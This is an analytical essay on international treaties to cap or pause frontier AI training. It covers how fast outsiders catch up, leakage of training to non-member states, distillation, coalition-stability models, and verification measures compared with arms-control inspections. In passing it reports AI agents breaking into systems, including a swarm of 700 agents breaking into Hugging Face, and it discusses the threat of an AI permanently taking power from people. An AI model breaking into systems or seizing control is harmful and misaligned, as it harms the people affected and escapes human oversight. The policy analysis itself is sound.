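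Other estimates are both lower and higher. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that puts the yearly improvement at two to six times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly later developers match a level of ability someone else has already reached, which is closer to an outsider's position. Its data for 2023 to 2025 suggest a yearly improvement of 16 to 60 times, but its forecast for the following year is about 20 times, with a range from 2 to 200.

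A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* also appeared, objected that most of the paper's result comes from a few models built with unusually wasteful methods, such as Grok 3. The commenter agreed that developers can later match such models with less compute. But if an efficient developer builds the first dangerous system, an outsider trying to match it will have less waste to eliminate.

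The table applies the formula to the same sixteenfold gap.

| Yearly fall in the compute required | Halving time | Arrival with fixed compute | Arrival if compute doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end, Epoch AI) | 12 months | 48 months | 24 months |
| 2.8 times (older figure) | 8 months | 32 months | 19 months |
| 10 times (best guess, Epoch AI) | 3.6 months | 14 months | 11 months |
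| 20 times (expected, MIRI) | 2.8 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| 50 times (high end, Epoch AI) | 2.1 months | 9 months | 7 months |

Doubling every year is a modest assumption for a country that can buy chips freely. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The assumption is optimistic for a country under export controls, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and this may fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

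The formula also assumes that every improvement helps a small training run as much as a large one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress so far has mostly favoured large runs. In experiments described in Epoch AI's essay, switching from an older type of neural network to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training about 6 times as efficient in a tiny run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. An outsider with few chips may therefore gain less than the table implies. The experiments were far smaller than any frontier run, though, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds at that scale. A training cap might also weaken the pattern, because researchers who can't use large runs have more reason to improve small ones.

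Most of the measured progress comes from developers in the countries that would sign. If they stopped their research as well as their training, the outsider would have to find the improvements on its own. In Gan's model, the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, this source runs out as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

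MIRI's argument for partial membership relies on the same effect. MIRI argues that a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. At the twentyfold yearly rate in MIRI's post, even a thousandfold gap would close in about 28 months. The claim therefore holds only if the agreement slows research substantially, but a cap on training alone would leave that research legal.

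*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty, estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Finke similarly assumes that American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the agreement elsewhere, the draft treaty estimates that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That is longer than the 14 months in the table, but the estimate is rough and the next developer may start from further behind.

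### Limited harm and effective defences

The weakest-link argument assumes that one failure is enough to ruin everything, but many failures would be less serious. The world recovered, for instance, from all the break-ins by AI systems that prompted the call from Finland and Norway. If most accidents are like those break-ins, the number of accidents matters more than whether one ever happens.

Partial coverage is worth more if the world can recover from accidents. In the example with the reckless outsider, the agreement reduces the expected number of accidents over ten years from 2.8 to about 1.2. If the world recovers from each accident, the agreement prevents more than half of the damage. If the first accident is final, the agreement only reduces the chance of it happening within ten years from 94 to 71 per cent, or by about a quarter.

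Defences can reduce the outsider's importance further. Suppose that better computer security, disease surveillance and emergency planning stop four out of five failures before they become catastrophes, whichever project causes them. With the reckless outsider, the annual risk then falls from 25.0 per cent to 5.5 per cent without an agreement, or to 2.4 per cent with one. The four-fifths is invented, like the other figures, but a government could reasonably use this argument to refuse a treaty and spend the money on defences instead. A supporter of the treaty could reply that defences take time to build, and that even a 14-month delay would help. Finke counts both safety research and society's resilience as preparedness, and notes that nobody yet has a good way to tell when preparedness has lowered the risk enough.

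The objection is strongest for harms that people cause with AI as a tool. The draft treaty accepts that humanity would probably survive cyberattacks, engineered diseases and economic upheaval, even on an unprecedented scale. Its main concern is an AI system capable enough to take power from people permanently. Defences that stop four out of five ordinary attacks may do nothing against such a system, because it could look for an attack they don't stop. Governments and experts disagree most about whether anyone will build one soon and whether it would behave that way. An agreement with 80 per cent coverage can seem a large success to someone who thinks this unlikely, but will seem mainly a delay to someone who expects it within a few years.

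Recovery also becomes harder once a dangerous model exists. Barnett notes that the largest open-weight models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and that a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. Other states could not confirm that the owner of a dangerous model had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore classes creating such a model as almost impossible to reverse, but classes refusing international verification as reversible. A country that refuses can still sign later, but it may have trained a dangerous model by then.

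## How gaps in membership weaken the rules inside them

A country outside an agreement can do harm without building a dangerous system itself. It can host data centres for companies whose own governments have capped training, hire their researchers, or let its firms undercut competitors that have to follow the rules. This makes restraint less effective or more expensive for member countries. If it becomes expensive enough, some countries will leave or never join.

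### Measuring leakage

Leakage is restricted activity that reappears in non-parties because parties restricted it. Climate economists measure it as a ratio:

leakage rate = increase outside ÷ cut inside.

Suppose the parties to an AI agreement cut 100 units of risky training and 30 units reappear in countries outside it. The leakage rate is 30 per cent, and the world's total falls by 70 units. For carbon dioxide, that fall would measure the benefit, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted. But training may be more dangerous in a country that requires no testing or security. If each of the 30 units is four times as risky as a unit it replaced, the agreement removes 100 units of risk but adds 120 elsewhere, so total risk rises by 20 units even though the world is doing less training.

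An agreement backfires in this way whenever the leakage rate times the relative risk of the leaked activity exceeds 1. At 30 per cent leakage, the leaked training would have to be more than 3.3 times as risky as the training it replaced.

Nobody knows the leakage rate for AI, but climate policy suggests a possible range. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed research on schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Across 25 modelling studies, estimates ran from −8.25 to 90 per cent, with a mean of 27 per cent. Leakage can be negative because clean technology developed under the rules may spread to countries without them. Something similar could happen with AI if the parties used a pause to do safety research and published it.

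Those figures are forecasts. Studies of what companies did after the schemes began found that some moved investment out of regions covered by the EU's scheme and China's pilot schemes, but results for trade in goods are mixed. Caron (2022), in *Empirical evidence and projections of carbon leakage: some, but not too much, probably*, found that the literature reaches no clear conclusion about how large the problem is.

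Leakage also tends to fall as coverage rises. In the review by Chen and colleagues, the leakage rate is nearly 5 percentage points lower for each additional 10 per cent of the world's emissions that a scheme covers. One of the studies they cite estimated that leakage through lost competitiveness would drop from 28 to 3 per cent if China joined the EU's efforts. Leakage can be much higher when a country acts alone. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) estimates that a Danish carbon tax would have a leakage rate of about 70 per cent, so the world's emissions would fall by only about 30 per cent of Denmark's own cut. The study attributes this to EU climate policies, which suggests that leakage depends on the rules surrounding a country as well as on its size.

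Leakage could be greater or smaller for AI than for carbon. A steelmaker has to build a plant elsewhere to escape a carbon price, while an AI developer can rent a distant data centre over the internet. But far fewer countries have the chips for frontier training than have coal to burn. Chip prices could add to leakage, as energy prices do in climate policy. When regulated countries burn less coal, coal becomes cheaper for everyone else. Similarly, a training cap that reduced the parties' demand for chips would make chips cheaper for non-parties, unless the parties also restricted sales.

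### Routes already in use

MIRI lists many ways that countries that don't join its draft treaty could undermine it. There has never been an international training cap, so nobody has observed any of them under one. The closest evidence comes from the American ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, which shows what companies do when a rule applies in one place and not in another.

Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reported in August that Chinese companies could legally rent computing power in Thailand or Malaysia on chips they could not buy. US export controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", as an investor puts it in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), so a customer in Shenzhen could legally log in to a data centre in southern Malaysia.

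The American government began to study this route seriously after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model's benchmark scores came close to those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips illegally and of using others remotely through a party in Thailand. But the agency that enforces the export controls had built its powers around the movement of physical goods, and Stanciuc thought it unclear whether those powers covered cloud computing.

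A new rule followed on 16 November, requiring overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements. Four days before the rule, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that some Chinese companies were contacting data centres outside China to reserve capacity before Washington could tighten the rules. A treaty that takes months to negotiate would give developers much more time to do the same.

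A training cap would have one advantage over export controls. A party to the cap could forbid its own companies to train above the limit anywhere, whereas the United States is using export controls to try to control what foreign companies do in third countries. The party would still need to find out what its companies were doing abroad, and a non-party would have no duty to help. MIRI also fears that a party's government might secretly move research to a non-party, or that other parties might suspect it of doing so.

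Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is better documented. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Anthropic's Claude models without permission. They allegedly created about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

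In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. The US agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and has made frontier models significantly quicker and cheaper for them to develop. These accounts come from a competitor and a rival government, so they are better evidence that distillation happens on a large scale than of how much it contributed to the Chinese models.

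Distillation could weaken a training cap because copying a model's abilities takes less compute than developing them independently, so the copy may fall below the threshold. The copy may also be more dangerous than the original. Anthropic expects distilled models to lack the original's safeguards against developing biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, which would make the relative risk in the leakage calculation greater than 1. But a distiller needs a stronger model to learn from, so distillation helps outsiders catch up with the parties more than it helps them overtake the parties.

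Open-weight releases move models in the opposite direction, from non-parties into parties. A cap stops a party's developers from training a model above the limit, but not its residents from downloading one. MIRI warns that a non-party might develop a model more capable than any available inside the agreement, which would make simply running AI more dangerous there.

AI models already spread easily across borders. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open model, and *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that the same chips and cloud services that give the United States its advantage also help Chinese models to spread. Even if a cap covered 95 per cent of the world's frontier training, one open-weight model from the other 5 per cent could reach users in every country that had signed. Those countries could forbid their cloud companies to host it,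 but people with their own chips could still run it.

### Routes that are mainly predictions

MIRI also expects some researchers to leave. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a handful who moved to a non-party could make a large difference to its programme. The size of that difference would depend on how many chips they could use there. In a country with few chips, they could still look for algorithms that need less compute, and this work might matter more in the long run.

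Price competition could turn companies in member countries against the agreement. Firms in non-member countries would not have to pay for testing and monitoring, so they could charge less. Companies that lost customers to them would then have a reason to lobby their own governments against membership. MIRI expects firms in non-member countries to lobby against joining too, since they could keep the profits from getting close to superintelligence but would not have to pay for a worldwide disaster.

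Lobbying has already played a part in the dispute over chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, pressed the American government to allow more sales to China and warned that the controls were encouraging Chinese companies to develop competing chips. His argument about leakage may be right even though it suited Nvidia. According to China Money Network, Washington loosened its restrictions on one of Nvidia's less powerful chips in 2026, but Beijing was reportedly hesitant to buy it as China's own chip industry advanced.

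The parties have to pay to monitor even harmless non-parties, to check that they remain harmless. Suppose there are 20 states, monitoring each non-party costs 1 unit a year, and the parties split the bill equally. If five states have joined, each pays 3 units to monitor the other fifteen. If fifteen have joined, each pays a third of a unit, or one-ninth as much. MIRI thinks the higher cost of joining early would discourage small countries most, since they have smaller economies and less capable intelligence services.

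Gan models two countries that pause AI development and monitor each other for secret violations. The pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter a violation costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so over time a secret project could reach the frontier at which development paused faster, leaving the other country less time to respond.

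In Gan's main example, the follower's 12-month catch-up time shrinks to less than 6 months after two years of pause. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not work even at the start. These figures depend on assumed inputs, and the model leaves out the cost of watching third countries. If the two parties also had to pay for that, the agreement would presumably fail sooner.

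### Why a stable agreement can be small

Agreements can stay small even if nothing leaks and monitoring is free. A self-enforcing agreement is one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Economists developed the idea for environmental treaties, which no world government can enforce, and *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies it to infectious disease. Members of such an agreement do more when a country joins and less when one leaves. This cutback takes some of the benefit away from the country that left, but it also hurts the remaining members.

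Barrett (1998) worked out how large such an agreement can be in *A Theory of International Cooperation*. All states in the model are identical. If z of them restrain themselves, each of those gets −c + dz and each of the others gets bz, where c is the cost of restraint, d is the benefit that each restrained state brings to every state that restrains itself, and b is the benefit it brings to every state that doesn't.

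Suppose there are 20 states, and each one that restrains itself loses 5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1.2. A state acting alone would lose 5 and gain 1.2, so it does nothing. If all 20 restrained themselves, each would gain 24 and lose 5, for a net gain of 19. Every state would prefer this to no restraint, but it is not stable.

| Members | Each member's net gain | What a member would get by leaving | Outcome |
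|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.2 | 0 | Members do better by giving up |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0, because the other four would give up | Stable |
| 6 | 2.2 | 6.0 | A member gains by leaving |
| 20 | 19.0 | 22.8 | A member gains by leaving |

With five members, the agreement would collapse if any one left. The other four would each be giving up 5 for 4.8 in benefits, so they would quit too, and the state that left first would get nothing. A sixth member would do better by leaving, because the other five would continue and it would get 6 without contributing, compared with 2.2 if it stayed. In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number above c ÷ d, which here is 5 ÷ 1.2, or about 4.2.

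The five-member agreement produces a total gain of 95 for the 20 states, a quarter of the 380 that full cooperation would produce. That share shrinks as the problem becomes more serious, and Barrett concludes that the international system is worst at cooperating when cooperation matters most. If each state's restraint were worth 2.6 to every state, full cooperation would produce 940, but only two states would join and the total gain would be 94. If it were worth just 0.26, all 20 would join, but the total gain would be 4.

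Barrett doubts that members of a large group could prevent this by credibly threatening to abandon restraint for good if anyone left, because carrying out the threat would hurt the remaining members and they would soon want to renegotiate. In the version of the model where states meet repeatedly, full cooperation is possible only if the number of states is no more than (b + c) ÷ d. With the figures above, the limit is again five.

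Barrett gets the same small agreement even when assuming that every member always keeps its promises, so better verification would not enlarge the agreement in this example. The assumption is based on international law, under which states are expected to obey the treaties they join but are not required to join any.

Barrett contrasts this with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, which nearly every country has joined. Industrial countries had so much to gain from banning ozone-depleting chemicals that each would have banned them even if acting alone. The treaty had to bring in poorer countries and prevent production from moving to countries outside it, which it did partly through trade penalties.

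Barrett's model assumes that all states are identical, which fits AI poorly. In the model, two states out of 20 would provide a tenth of the restraint, but the United States and China have about four-fifths of the world's AI compute. A very small agreement with the right members could therefore cover most frontier training. The model also assumes that every state's restraint brings some benefit, however many others refuse. That assumption is reasonable for racing pressure, but much less so for a weakest-link problem such as loss of control.

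### When restraint pays without a treaty

Barrett assumes that a state always loses by restraining itself alone, but for AI this depends on how dangerous the state thinks the technology is. A government that builds an unsafe system endangers its own people as well as everyone else's. If the government in the example believed that its own restraint would spare its country a loss of 5 or more, it would hold back whatever others did, even without a treaty.

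*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this possibility with two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safer. A pause is temporary, so a state that pauses can still win. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both states. The most important variable is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. A value of 3 means a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning safely would be good.

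Their formulas give two thresholds for each state. Above the lower one, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses too, and above the higher one, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. For two evenly matched states, the thresholds are as follows.

| Assumptions | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The winner gets everything | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
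| The loser gets 30% of the winner's benefit | Above 0.8 | Above 5.9 |
| The winner gets everything, but success is more uncertain | Above 0.8 | Above 2.2 |

In the first row, two governments that both put the figure at 1 will race, and two that both put it at 10 will pause without an agreement. If both put it at 5, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause and race if it doesn't. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and argue that it describes the race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing no matter what the other does.

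A treaty is most useful to governments between the two thresholds. They want to pause but need to know that their rival is pausing, so verification can determine whether they join, which it cannot do for the states in Barrett's model. Governments below the lower threshold would refuse even a perfectly verified pause unless they got something else in return.

A country that is far behind has more reason to refuse a pause than the leader does. Suppose the winner gets everything, and the leader has a 95 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The formulas then imply that the leader prefers to pause however mild a catastrophe would be. The follower will keep racing unless it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 3.9 times as bad as winning is good, because racing is its only realistic chance of overtaking the leader. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion.

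Disagreement about the danger can therefore divide governments even when they have similar interests and equally good information about their rivals. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue for an American refusal. They think AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and they expect the United States to benefit more than anyone from staying ahead. If they are right about both, their conclusion follows from the model, because the United States would give up large benefits to avoid a small risk.

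They also give a reason to refuse a treaty that could persuade even a government that fears AI. In their view, countries cheat on treaties when their security is at stake, and illiberal states would use American restraint to catch up or race ahead. Verification could address this problem, but they doubt that states would ever give inspectors the deep access to models and data that it would probably require.

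Roussel and colleagues believe governments are moving towards the conditions for a pause. They point to a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable, and to the summits and safety institutes that governments created from 2023. However, the American government has since rescinded the executive order they cite and rejected global AI governance, so public concern is an unreliable guide to what a state will do. The 15 per cent risk is an assumption based on surveys of researchers. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more states to the model would leave less room for a pause. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

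*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement between two rivals becomes more stable as it removes more danger, because each has more to lose by abandoning it. This seems to contradict Barrett, whose agreements have fewer members as the stakes rise, but the two cases differ in what happens after a state leaves. When one state leaves Barrett's six-member agreement, the other five carry on and the state that left still benefits. If the United States or China left an agreement between the two, the other would probably resume racing and both would lose the protection. A small country that left a broad agreement would be closer to Barrett's free rider.

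### How one refusal becomes several

Free riders in Barrett's model benefit from the members' restraint without restraining themselves, but they don't add to what members lose by holding back. With AI, a state that keeps racing may overtake those that have stopped, so each refusal gives other states another reason to refuse.

A small change in one government's attitude can decide whether most states join an agreement or none do. Suppose ten states differ in how many refusals they will tolerate. The first refuses whatever happens. The second will join only if everyone else does, the third will accept one refusal, the fourth two, and so on up to the tenth, which will accept eight. The first state's refusal makes the second refuse, their two refusals make the third refuse, and so on until nobody joins. But if the second state would accept one refusal, every state except the first would join.

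Governments would care more about which countries refused than how many. China's refusal would probably be enough to keep the United States out, while a refusal by a country with few chips might change nothing. MIRI predicts that reluctance could also spread through companies, because careful firms would not want to compete with reckless ones outside the agreement.

Fear could also break up an agreement already in effect. MIRI describes a state that tries to reach superintelligence, believing it can do so before anyone stops it. The parties might sabotage the project, but those with enough hardware of their own might doubt that the sabotage would work and start racing too. A notice period for withdrawal would not help much if they believed they had only weeks to respond.

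The process can also run in reverse, since each state that joins leaves members with one fewer rival to fear and monitor. The hard part is getting the first states to join. Many treaties address this by taking effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them, so that no country has to restrain itself while waiting for the rest. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their minimum, and suggests that such clauses usually serve to coordinate states rather than deter free riders. An AI treaty could name the countries whose ratification it needs, but if it named both the United States and China, either could prevent it from taking effect.

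## Inspection and disclosure: how much access states allow

A government that would pause AI development if it trusted its rival to do the same needs a way to check, and every check gives away some information. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also learn who rents them, how the operator cools them and how hard it would be to break in. Harack, Trager and colleagues describe this as the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*, where a state believes that the openness it needs to prove its compliance will make it less secure.

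The tradeoff is sharpest when a state has to prove it has not done something. A developer can prove it ran a safety test by showing the test. But to prove that nobody in the country carried out a forbidden training run, the state has to account for every place where one could have happened, including places it would rather keep secret.

### Six measures, from least to most intrusive

Measures that require a state to give up some secrecy differ mainly in who decides what outsiders see. A state decides what goes into its own incident reports, but a foreign auditor stationed in a laboratory sees much of what the staff see.

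| Measure | What outsiders learn | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Failures that the state chooses to disclose | Developers, intelligence agencies |
| Compute declarations | How many chips there are, where, and who uses them | Armed forces, cloud companies, owners of smuggled chips |
| Remote monitoring | When data centres are busy and how hard they work | Armed forces, cloud customers |
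| Routine inspections | Equipment, layout and security at declared sites | Data-centre operators, armed forces |
| Challenge inspections | Whatever is at a site that the accuser picks | Armed forces above all |
| Foreign auditors in laboratories | Research plans, code and training methods, perhaps model weights | Developers, their investors, the leading country |

The United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026 without settling their other disputes about AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, interviewed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), thinks such a system doesn't require the two governments to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, notes that companies have no part in the channel and wonders whether the governments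 would use it effectively. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

Even a voluntary report reveals information that a rival could use. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A full report of such an incident would show a rival what the agents could do and which weaknesses they had found. Nuclear accidents raised a similar problem. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, states adopted a convention that requires them to report accidents likely to spread radiation across borders but lets each state decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A reporting rule for AI would probably have the same gap.

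Compute declarations are harder to keep vague. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The compute provider then confirms the notification before granting access. The board considers this technically feasible but warns that even basic facts such as location and capacity could reveal other strategic information. China would have an additional difficulty, because an honest declaration would have to include its smuggled chips.

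Declarations also need to be checked. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for checks on exported American chips that could be ready in about a year. The checks cover whether the chips are still in an authorised place, whether the organisation using them is legitimate, and whether it is using them for a prohibited purpose. They think these methods could also help to monitor international agreements. But a foreign buyer may accept such checks to get the chips. The United States already has most of the world's chips, so it would have to accept checks on its own territory in return only for the same access elsewhere.

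Remote monitoring replaces occasional statements with a continuous record. Under one proposal, chips would report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This may reveal only the chip's country or region, less than an inspector would learn. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that the chips would probably need better protection against tampering before a rival could rely on the reported locations.

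Routine inspections need no new technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify* points out more broadly that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet. So the less a state allows inspectors to see, the more the agreement depends on those unfinished tools.

A challenge inspection takes away the host's control over time and place. The accuser could choose a military base or an intelligence agency's data centre, where inspectors might come across secrets that have nothing to do with AI. Foreign auditors inside a laboratory would be even more intrusive, because they would see how the developer's researchers think. They might also get near the model weights, whose loss would be the most damaging because a rival with the weights has the whole model. *Hardware-Level Governance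 of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the size of frontier models may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect. This is only modest reassurance, because the weights take up so little storage.

### How the order compares with arms control

In arms control, governments have accepted these measures in a less regular order than they would if they objected only to intrusion. In that case, they would generally accept the less intrusive measures first and resident foreigners last.

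The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its basic agreements concentrated on the material and sites that a state declared. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state may accept or refuse. *Additional Protocol* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2021) explains that the protocol gives inspectors wider access to information and places so they can also look for undeclared activity. They can take environmental samples and visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site.

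Most states have accepted the Additional Protocol. The IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with the protocol in force in June 2025, out of 191 with safeguards agreements, and Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026. But acceptance was often slow. IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists twelve states that had signed the protocol but not brought it into force by the end of 2024. One of them, Malaysia, which is now an important host of AI data centres, had signed in 2005. The United States signed in 1998 but did not bring the protocol into force until 2009, and its version allows it to exclude activities that bear directly on its national security.

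Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria are not on the list. Brazil opposes making a voluntary measure the standard for everyone, according to the website Hiroshima for Peace. Brazil has also protected its industrial secrets under the basic agreement. In 2004 it refused to let IAEA inspectors see its uranium centrifuges in full, and the agency settled for methods that left most of the machinery hidden. An AI company might ask for a similar arrangement.

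Iran withdrew access that it had given inspectors. It signed the protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force, applied it provisionally from January 2016, and stopped in February 2021. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the IAEA could not verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. It also reports that the IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, but is still evaluating 63 others that have accepted both the basic agreement and the protocol. This is a warning for AI, because it can take years to show that a state is hiding nothing, even when the state has let inspectors in and they are looking for a radioactive material.

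The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest right of challenge inspection in any global treaty. Any of its 193 parties can demand an inspection anywhere on another party's territory. The host can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter, but it can't refuse the inspection. The treaty's executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

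No party has ever used this right, even though Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that states do not invoke challenge inspections against a violator backed by a great power, as Syria was by Russia. States also hesitate because the accuser may have to reveal the source of its suspicions, will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand in return. States therefore find it easy to accept an intrusive measure that they don't expect anyone to use.

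If an agreement gives each country a quota of short-notice inspections, no country has to accuse another of cheating to get access. New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, let each side make up to 18 inspections a year without giving a reason. An AI agreement could copy this, but a quota doesn't protect inspections from a wider dispute between the countries, as when Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023.

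The United States refused much milder access for biology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but provides no inspectors. By 2001, after six years of talks, negotiators had drafted a protocol that combined declarations, visits to declared facilities and investigations of suspected violations. The American delegation rejected it that July, arguing that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk without making cheating much easier to detect, and the negotiations collapsed. American drug companies had objected to the visits. Six weeks after the rejection, the New York Times revealed that the government had been secretly researching defences against biological weapons, including some work that inspectors might have asked about.

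The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 should have been much harder to accept if intrusiveness were all that mattered. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile with a stage that looked much like one from the banned SS-20, so neither satellites nor occasional visits could show which missile it was producing.

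The inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for something the size of a truck, so they could find it by standing at the gate, without entering the production halls or reading the engineers' drawings. Under the biological protocol, drug companies feared that inspectors would see the knowledge that made their products valuable. The United States also got information it badly wanted from Votkinsk, in exchange for admitting the same number of Soviet inspectors, whereas in 2001 the American government thought it would learn little from the biological protocol.

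The ranking thus shows roughly how much a measure exposes, but it doesn't reliably predict what governments will accept, because they also consider whether inspectors can check compliance without learning anything else and whether the result is worth having. On the first of these, a data centre falls somewhere between a missile factory and a drug laboratory, because inspectors can count chips from the aisle, but the rule they are checking may concern what the chips compute.

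### Evidence from 99 compliance mechanisms

The Votkinsk example comes from a larger analysis by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, published in June 2026. They used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, which covers 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 33 arms-control treaties dated 1959 to 2015. They sorted the inspectors into three types: states that inspect each other, a new organisation that the treaty creates, and an existing organisation that takes on the job.

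Treaties between two states relied on mutual inspection 95 per cent of the time and on institutional inspectors 4.9 per cent of the time. Treaties among many states relied on institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. Two governments can arrange to inspect each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

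The database also covers national technical means, which are a state's own tools for watching other states from outside, such as satellites. All 10 clauses that forbid interference with these tools, and all 7 that forbid concealment, are in two-party treaties. A promise by many countries not to obstruct one another's monitoring of AI would therefore be new.

Based on these patterns, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation with its own inspectors. It would rely first on a network that collects data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely and others when the data looked odd. A strange enough reading would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make the accusation. This is a sensible answer to the disuse of challenge inspections, but states would have to agree on the triggers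 in advance, and a state that expected to set one off would have good reason to argue for a high threshold.

The numbers are better evidence about how states write treaties than about what works, because the database counts a mechanism whether or not anyone ever used it. The percentages would fit 3 of 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties and 18 of 38 in the others, so a few clauses could shift them noticeably. The sample also includes only concluded treaties, which leaves out failures such as the biological protocol. If unacceptable inspections tend to prevent treaties, the treaties that exist will make inspection look more acceptable than it is.

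Andersson Sundén and colleagues point to three differences between AI and older subjects of inspection. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work for chemical weapons, but AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

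### How verification could reveal less

Inspectors at a missile factory could learn one fact without seeing everything else, and researchers are trying to make the same kind of inspection possible for AI. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the aim as "structured transparency", in which the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, while weights, training data and customers' data stay private.

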